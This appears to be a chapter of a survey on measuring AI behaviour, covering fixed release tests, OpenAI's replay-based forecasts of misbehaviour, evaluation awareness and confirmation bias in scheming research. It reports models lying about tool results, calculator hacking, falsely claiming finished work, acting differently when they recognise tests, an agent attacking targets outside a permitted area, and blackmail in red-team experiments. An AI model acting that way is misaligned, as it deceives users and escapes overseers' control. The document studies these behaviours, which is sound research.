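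### Repeating a fixed test on each release

Researchers can give every new model the same test instead of combining different studies of different models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a set of such tests. Their prompts and scoring rules stay fixed and public, so a difference between two releases cannot come from a change in the questions.

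The scoring method depends on how much interpretation the behaviour needs. A program checks one-word answers for an exact match. Several language models label longer conversations using written definitions, and people check a sample of the labels. For coding agents, a program compares the agent's actions with the agent's report of them. The tests that need only a model cost a median of three cents per model, and the coding test costs about two dollars for each combination of model and software.

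At these prices, one person can repeat a test with more models or new questions and see which results still hold. The table compares early results with later ones.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Name one example of a category, such as a tree | Newer models in the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families mostly give more conventional answers | No clear trend across six major providers when small and large models are analysed separately |
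| Agree or disagree after "right?" | In every family, "right?" makes older models agree more than a neutral question does, and newer models agree less | Five families out of six show this switch, but it is clear with only one of three wordings |
| Resist a user who keeps pushing for four messages | Newer models give in less often | The same pattern in six new scenes |

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) expanded the one-word test from 44 models to 105 and from 31 prompts to 96. Models still converged on the same answers. "Oak" made up 95% of all trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". But the correlation between release order and unusual answers weakened from −0.27 to −0.12 when Parikh separated small models from large ones, and was no longer statistically significant. The apparent trend may have come partly from comparing older large models with newer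 small ones.

In a stricter follow-up to the test with persistent users, Parikh wrote six new scenes and recorded the predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results (preregistration). Models with higher scores on a general capability index again gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.64 in the original scenes. Newer models are also more capable, so the test cannot separate the effect of capability from that of being newer.

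Some differences between companies were less stable. Six ways of resisting or giving in had differed significantly at first, and four did so again in the new scenes. The rate at which models gave in also varied widely in these scenes, from 7% for Anthropic's models to 58% for Meta's. Much of this difference came from one scene, in which a student leaves nursing school to run an online shop and wants the model to be happy about it. Taking back a warning counted as giving in, though some readers would consider it a reasonable response.

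The coding test has had no such follow-up, and its results come from three runs of each scenario. It still shows why a record should include the program the model was used in. When users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the conflict in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI and in all six in another program, OpenCode.

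Repeating a test can also show whether a model has changed while keeping the same name. Parikh gave 41 models the original 31 one-word prompts again after about three months. Their combined answers had changed about as much as expected by chance, so the passage of time was unlikely to explain differences between releases. This is reassuring about one-word answers, but it doesn't rule out changes in other behaviour.

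A fixed public test can also enter the training data of later models, so Parikh recommends adding new scenes alongside the old ones. If a new model improves only on the old scenes, a likely reason is that it was trained on them.

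## Testing whether laboratory results hold in real use

To find out whether a difference between models on a fixed test also appears in real use, researchers have to measure the same behaviour in the same way in both settings. Otherwise a gap between the rates in the two settings could come from a difference in measurement. Before comparing anything, they therefore settle the definition of a case, the grader and its instructions, the unit of counting and the rule for choosing conversations, and keep them the same throughout.

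OpenAI published forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content, but later changed its forecasting system so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with the model's real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If only the grader had changed, the company could have run the new one over the old replies, but a change in how replies are produced requires producing them all again.

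### Replaying real conversations

The figures for calculator hacking came from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
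3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds anything important to its list and freezes a grader prompt for each behaviour.
5. The share of replies that each grader flags becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users.

The random sample is what allows the team to read a flagged share as a forecast, unlike a failure rate on hand-picked prompts.

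The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts only partly predate the model's release. After the release, the team improved its replay system, registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026 and first looked at the real rates the next day. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective.

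### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

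The gap between the replays and the hard prompts is less impressive than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the replays were right in nine out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. The 13 cases are also the ones where the real rate changed a lot, which nobody knows before release. Across all 27 comparable cases, the replays were right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

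Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 10 is the same distance as 10 to 100. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The table shows some of the successes and failures, all per 100,000 replies.

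| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team's main test asked whether the replays beat the assumption that nothing would change. It scored each forecast p by how probable p made the real result, which was K flagged replies out of N:

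loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The replays had a lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average loss was slightly higher, so they showed no sign of an overall gain (p = 0.66).

This score depends mostly on the common behaviours. The replays lost about as much on fabricated facts as they gained on lying about tools, and they lost more on calculator hacking. A single typing error changed which method had the lower average loss. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a bad guide to the new one and put the replays ahead.

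The replays may still be useful for detecting large changes, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. They came closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Some of this difference was bound to appear, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group.

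Comparing two replays can also remove an error that affects both. For harassment, the replays gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's real rate would have forecast about 54, much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. OpenAI now reports changes by comparing replays. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so with ten categories it should expect about one false alarm.

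The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, and its audit of real use found none. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times. The rule of three would give a much lower limit, but only if the audit recognised every case. The team's limit requires the audit to recognise any behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence that it can do so is that it found one behaviour, calculator hacking, in replays of GPT-5.1.

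### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things (the inputs) or because the replay does not work like the real product (the environment). Williams and colleagues' replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations separates the two:

forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

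Dividing the forecast by the replay rate isolates the error from the inputs, because only the inputs differ between the two. Dividing the replay rate by the real rate isolates the error from the environment, because only the environment differs. Suppose the forecast is 4, the replay on the model's own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. The first ratio is 0.8 and the second is 0.25, so the forecast is a fifth of the real rate and most of the error comes from the environment. The two errors can also cancel if one doubles the rate and the other halves it. The forecast will then match the real rate even though the replay does not.

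With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the environment differed mainly because the replays generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But that check covered disallowed content, so it does not show whether a forecast of calculator hacking would now be accurate.

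Coding agents are harder to replay, because they read files, run commands and contact other computers. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

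The team tested the imitation by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked this extra information and 49.5% when the imitator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. However, the team had refined the imitator against this judge, so another judge might notice different flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later study of that model, a different judge picked wrongly 42.6% of the time.

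### Recognising a test and acting differently

Replays of real conversations should also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model labelled each finished transcript as a test or as real use. Other graders searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about grading or oversight. The table gives the percentage of transcripts for each measure.

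| Material | Labelled a test by the detector | Model writes that its alignment is being tested | Model reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

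The detector's lowest figure for any traditional test was 98.9%. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked, or that it behaved differently as a result. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, it never wrote that its alignment was being tested, although the detector recognised nearly every transcript as a test. Most of the 26.8% comes from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which made up more than half of the runs. A competition maths problem is also easy to recognise as a test, but recognising it gives the model little reason to change its answer.

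A model can recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers examining the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of this in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test prompts and real prompts differently internally, which is evidence that they recognise tests but not that they change their behaviour.

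To test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, an experiment must change that recognition while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it acted as if it were in real use. This shows that the technique can work, though the researchers tested it on a model they had trained to have the problem.

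Other studies find smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little effect on their behaviour. In another, by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. So the effect probably has to be measured separately for each model and behaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when a model suspects it is being tested, it may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. The second possibility came up when the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges and Astra attacked targets outside the permitted area. Its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks.

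For ordinary chat, replays largely avoid the problem, because GPT-5.2 rated them no more test-like than real conversations. But forecasts from realistic replays can still be wrong, and the one for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

Coding agents still sometimes show awareness of being tested when their tasks are replayed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains Astra's better behaviour, but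 it cannot rule out awareness that did not appear in Astra's written reasoning.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the models' rates in real use.

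The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. With errors of this size, an outsider could probably notice a tenfold difference in a common behaviour, but not rely on a difference of 50%.

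The companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models. About 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in tests using WildChat conversations, at about the rate seen in real use. The models in the original conversations did not do this, so the method can reveal faults specific to the new model.

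WildChat was a much poorer guide to six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, with errors about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders face two further obstacles. First, they cannot see the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders can read but the company does not publish. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Second, OpenAI generated the replies with the full set of safety systems used in its product, so a researcher who reaches the model through an API may be testing a slightly different system.

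An outsider can still replay the same conversations with models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked those 11 models almost identically (rank correlation of 0.97).

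The agreement between the two methods may reflect general quality rather than dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. The ranking hardly changed when o3 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, but OpenAI made both, so this is weak evidence that the judges do not favour OpenAI's models. Only OpenAI has compared WildChat with real rates, so nobody knows whether it predicts rates equally well for other companies' models.

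### The same questions in 800 accounts

Outside researchers can also study real use by asking users for help. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account and sent back the answers. The researchers also ran the prompts the way most benchmarks do, through a programming interface that gives the model no information about the user. Both tests used the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

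On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the models gave more varied answers in real accounts than through the interface. When asked for companies the user might like, they recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the interface but only 35% in real accounts. This variety may be good for recommendations, since people like different companies, but it is harder to defend on a factual question. On one medical question from the MMLU benchmark, the models gave all four possible answers in real accounts, including some that never appeared through the interface.

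Personalisation can change both the average rate of a behaviour and how much the rate varies between users. Suppose a model without memory of past conversations flatters users in 2% of replies. With that memory, it flatters 90% of users in 1% of replies and the other 10% in 21%. The average rises only to 3%, but one user in ten is now flattered about ten times as often. A million tests without memory would measure the 2% rate very precisely but would not reveal either change.

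The results from the 800 accounts do not prove that personalisation caused the whole difference, because a chat product may also have hidden instructions and other settings that the interface lacks. Asking the same questions in new accounts with memory switched off would have separated these causes.

Simulated users give cleaner evidence, because the researchers added only a personal profile or an old WildChat conversation to the prompt. They asked 514 MMLU questions as ten such users, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every one than in any ordinary run. The scores varied between users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Recommendations varied more with simulated profiles than in real accounts, so more variety does not necessarily make a simulation more realistic.

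About half of the people who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. The researchers checked 50 links to the original chats and found 32 usable. Of these, 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, and four included earlier conversation although participants had been told to start a new chat. The models' answers to the four benchmark questions were already known to vary, so a typical question would probably show a smaller effect.

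A replayed conversation includes what the user has written so far. But if the product also uses memories from other conversations, the replay has to restore those too.

### What a matching rate can miss

Rare failures are the most obvious gap. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure seems likely, then giving them less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. For example, if risky conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each should be given a weight of 1/50. This works only if the researchers can guess which conversations are likely to contain failures.

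Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on tools or abilities that did not exist at the time. This seriously limits their use in testing long-running agents, whose new failures OpenAI discovered only by using the agents internally.

Users also change over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. Replaying the most recent conversations should help. The replay also stops after one reply, so it cannot show whether a user learns to rely on the new model or finds a way around its refusals. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

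An error in the shared grader is the hardest to notice, because even a perfect match between the forecast and the real rate would not reveal it. False flags can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the replay contains 2 real cases per 100,000 replies and real use contains 20, but the grader also flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 in both. The measured rates are then 32 and 50, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of about 1.6 when it is actually off by a factor of 10.

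A frozen grader can also work less well on a newer model. OpenAI judged Astra's misbehaviour in the coding replays from its written reasoning, but found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. Missed cases could therefore explain part of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34. To check, people could label a sample of both models' actions, including many that the grader did not flag, without seeing the reasoning.

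## Confirmation bias when the analyst designed the experiments

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe, and to accept it more readily than evidence against it. The risk is particularly high in research on AI behaviour because the same person often picks the conversations to read, writes the test scenarios, adjusts the grader and decides what the results mean. Even an honest and careful investigator can then find the same false pattern in several sources.

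### How one hunch becomes three sources

Suppose an investigator reads a conversation in which a coding assistant hides its own mistake from an angry user. She suspects that the model does this to angry users in general, but it actually hides 10% of its mistakes, whatever the user's mood.

The analyst searches the logs for angry users and finds 200 conversations in which the assistant made a mistake. It hid the mistake in 20 of them, which looks like strong support for her hypothesis. She doesn't search for calm users, with whom the assistant also hid its mistakes 10% of the time.

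Next she writes scenarios for an experiment. When she tests her first drafts, the model admits its mistakes, so she decides the drafts are unrealistic and rewrites them until it stops admitting them. By then the angry user in her scenarios also sets a tight deadline and asks for a one-line answer, while the calm user in the control does neither.

Then she adjusts the grader. When it passes a reply to an angry user that seems evasive to her, she adds an example to its instructions. When it flags a reply to a calm user, she rereads the reply, decides it is just brief, and adds an exception. Each change is reasonable, but she is looking for missed cases in one arm and false flags in the other. If 10 replies in every 100 are evasive in both arms, the grader might flag 15 in the angry-user arm and 6 in the calm-user arm.

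The analyst checks the results after every 100 runs and stops when the difference is statistically significant. One model shows the opposite pattern, and she leaves it out because she thinks it is probably too weak to recognise anger. She would have kept it if it had agreed with her. Later researchers have struggled to repeat a classic experiment on whether rats can work out a shortcut, and *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* suggests that similar decisions could have inflated the original result, through lenient scoring and exclusions made after the fact.

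Finally, she looks for published studies and cites two papers that report that hostile prompts make models less honest. A third paper found no effect, so she reads its methods more critically, notices the small sample and leaves it out, although the first two also had small samples.

She can report that logs, an experiment and the literature all agree, but her expectation shaped all three, so their agreement is weak evidence. If her choices would have led to agreement half the time without any real pattern, the likelihood ratio is at most 2 (the 1/f limit from earlier, with f = 0.5). This would raise a starting probability of 0.2 that the pattern is real to at most 0.33, compared with 0.94 for the three independent sources in the earlier example.

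### Observers who know the answer

The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, compares trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody did. To test addition, two people each whispered a number in his ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

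Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking the horse, Hans, a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans stopped tapping when he saw their heads move up. The questioners, including Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, didn't know they were making these movements.

Von Osten's own experiments supported his theory that Hans could hear questions von Osten spoke only inwardly. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in the 20 trials where von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, and every answer right in the 28 trials where he thought he hadn't. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers even when he supposedly couldn't hear. Von Osten's expectations had apparently changed his own movements, which produced the results he predicted.

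He also sorted unclear trials in a way that suited him. In one series, Hans wore small blinders that didn't always stop him from seeing the questioner:

| Could Hans see the questioner? | Trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 24% |
| Undecided | 39 | 72% |
| Yes | 44 | 82% |

Von Osten counted the undecided trials as ones in which Hans could not see. That raised the success rate without sight from 24% to about 53%, and made it look as if Hans didn't need to see anyone. With larger blinders, which left less doubt about whether he could see, the rate without sight was 6%.

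Experimenters' expectations can also affect the results of ordinary laboratory work. Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, gave students ordinary rats at random, but told some that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes and others that their rats had been bred to be bad at them. The students with supposedly bright rats recorded better performance. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, describes a version in which students trained rats to press a lever. The groups with supposedly bright rats again got better results, though the difference was only statistically significant after the researchers pooled five classes (p = 0.02).

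The students may have handled the "bright" rats better, or scored them more generously. Born describes another experiment that isolates the scoring. In it, 157 veterinary students watched what they thought were two videos of pigs, one showing pigs bred to be sociable. Both were the same footage, but one copy was mirrored and its brightness slightly changed. The students reported more friendly behaviour and less aggression in the supposedly sociable pigs, with a combined difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The students had nothing to gain from this result, whereas a researcher may have a publication at stake.

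Researchers can estimate the size of this bias by comparing blinded studies, in which the person recording the data doesn't know which group is which, with unblinded ones. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compares 83 such pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology. Effects were about 27% larger on average without blinding, and the unblinded study had the larger effect in 53 pairs. Earlier analyses of clinical trials had given estimates of 22% to 68%. The paired studies differed in other ways too, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.

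Other reviews found much smaller differences. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* covered 7,140 comparisons and found no overall effect of blinding the assessors. Blinding made no significant difference to measurements of the volume of damaged brain tissue, but it slightly reduced the measured effects on behaviour. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a similar split in medicine, where unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes but made almost no difference when reviewers pooled subjective and objective outcomes. The risk therefore seems to depend on how much judgement the measurement needs. Expectations have little room to affect the result when a program checks for an exact answer, and much more when a person decides whether a reply is "evasive".

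### Twelve analyses and one significant result

Expectation can also enter through the analysis. Suppose the investigator has three possible graders, two thresholds for counting a case and two rules for excluding failed runs. That gives her 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. If there is no real effect, each has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be:

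1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

So she would have a 46% chance of finding something to report, and could easily come to believe the successful analysis was the most sensible one.

Her real risk of at least one false positive is lower than 46%, because all 12 analyses use the same replies. The average number of false positives is still 0.6 (12 × 0.05), but they tend to occur together. An unusual sample might produce five at once, while most samples produce none. If the 12 analyses fell into four independent groups of three that always agreed, the risk would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all 12 always agreed, it would be 5%.

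Checking the results as they come in also raises the chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced looks at the same growing sample give about a 14% chance, lower than the 23% from five independent tests, because each look includes the earlier data.

All these figures apply only if the labels are equally accurate in both arms. Otherwise, each analysis can have a false-positive rate much higher than 5%, and collecting more data raises it further.

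In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. This happened for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with small ones, mostly because the models' labels missed a real effect.

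An analyst who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect according to human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Readers would have almost no way to tell, because each combination looks reasonable when reported alone.

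These percentages depend on treating the human labels as the truth. An effect that isn't significant with human labels may still exist, so some of the "false positives" could be correct. The texts were also mostly political and social, and error rates may differ when a model grades another model's replies.

Changing the prompt could reverse an individual result, but no style of prompt was reliably safer. Human labels helped more than the choice of prompt. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but some increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

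### Ape language and AI scheming

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming has been repeating mistakes made by scientists who tried to teach language to apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers were often very attached to the apes they worked with. They wrote down the most impressive combinations of signs without estimating how many would have occurred by chance.

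The psychologist Herbert Terrace also hoped to show that a chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. But he documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers, which gave him a complete record that could prove him wrong, and he analysed the signs statistically. After watching many hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and repeatedly asked for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace published these findings in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

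Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributing beliefs and intentions to models without enough evidence.

A well-known example is GPT-4's attempt to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. GPT-4 told the worker that it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model, yet people often cite this as a case of an AI deceiving a human to get what it wants. Another study, about cheating at chess, included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack", though these may just have been bad moves.

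Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the papers they discuss, welcomed much of the criticism but argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. He considers them essential for a claim about propensity, because researchers can get a model to show almost any tendency by instructing it to. For a claim about capability, one demonstration can be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls matter least in red-teaming, where researchers search for failures, because a single exception disproves a claim such as "the model always follows its specification".

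Hubinger's argument about exceptions is correct, but researchers still have to show that they have found one. The TaskRabbit transcript may prove that GPT-4 told a lie, but not that the model would have come up with the plan by itself. A chess move isn't evidence of cheating if the model just played badly. An anecdote therefore needs a full record of what the researchers contributed and a check for more ordinary explanations. Any claim about why the model behaved as it did, such as "because we threatened to replace it", still needs a control.

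He also counts the 2025 blackmail experiments as red-teaming, and says that the researchers made this very clear. That is a fair reply to the complaint that they only "admitted" it in supplementary material. However, an existence proof needs only one case, and the researchers published rates of up to 96%. Many readers will take such a number as a measure of how the model tends to behave, whatever caveats the paper includes.

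Summerfield and colleagues are right that those experiments say little about how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. But the experiments did include a control, and the harmful behaviour nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the threats. *Lessons from a Chimp* also doesn't count how many scheming studies lack controls. It supports the claim with selected examples, which is close to the practice it criticises. (It also says that Clever Hans responded to his trainer's breathing, though Pfungst found that breathing made no difference.)

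Cues are usually easier to find in tests of language models than in tests of apes. Nim's trainers cued him with gestures that nobody had written down. A language model usually receives everything as text, so other researchers can search the prompt for cues, remove them and run the test again. They can only do this if the prompt is public, and the prompt for the TaskRabbit test is not.

The disagreement about language is harder to settle. Hubinger thinks terms such as "goals" and "beliefs" are the clearest way to describe the character a model plays, and that the default assistant is the character most users meet. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. Researchers can test whether a character's goals carry over to other situations, and a paper can report what the model did before offering either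 interpretation.

### Predictions fixed in advance

The investigator could have avoided many of her problems by writing down her plan before seeing any results. A good preregistration includes the hypothesis, the scenarios, the grader, the number of runs and the rules for leaving data out. This takes time and makes it harder to follow up a surprise, though researchers can still report unplanned analyses if they label them as such. Preregistering a biased scenario does not make it less biased.

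Preregistration is also easier to abuse with language models than in clinical trials. An experiment may take only minutes, so someone could run it privately, see the result and then register a "prediction". Sealing predictions before anyone can know the outcome is safer. OpenAI registered its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 a day before looking at the real rates, but outsiders have to trust that nobody looked earlier.

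In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) combined sealed predictions with held-out data, meaning data set aside for a final test. They asked models to predict their own behaviour, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked the same question about AI agents in general. The researchers developed their methods on one part of the data, wrote down 13 predictions with numerical limits, and then analysed the held-out part once. Nine of their predictions held, one held partly and three did not. The table gives five of them, and all the numbers are correlations or differences between correlations.

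| Prediction | Result on held-out data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models' general descriptions of themselves correlate with their behaviour at 0.17 or less | 0.03 | Held |
| Asking about "you" improves predictions by less than 0.05 compared with asking about AI agents in general | −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04) | Held |
| Models predict themselves better than they predict other models mainly on two of the tests (by 0.21 and 0.17 in the development data) | −0.11 and 0.03 | Failed |
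| A model's behaviour in invented scenarios is a better guide if the scenario writer sees the real test questions (by 0.22 in the development data) | −0.01 | Failed |
| The largest models describe themselves no better than small ones, to within 0.05 | 0.02 better (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17) | Too imprecise to confirm |

The two clear failures had looked like real findings in the development data. Researchers notice results that stand out, and results often stand out partly by luck. Without the held-out data, both would probably have gone into the paper as discoveries.

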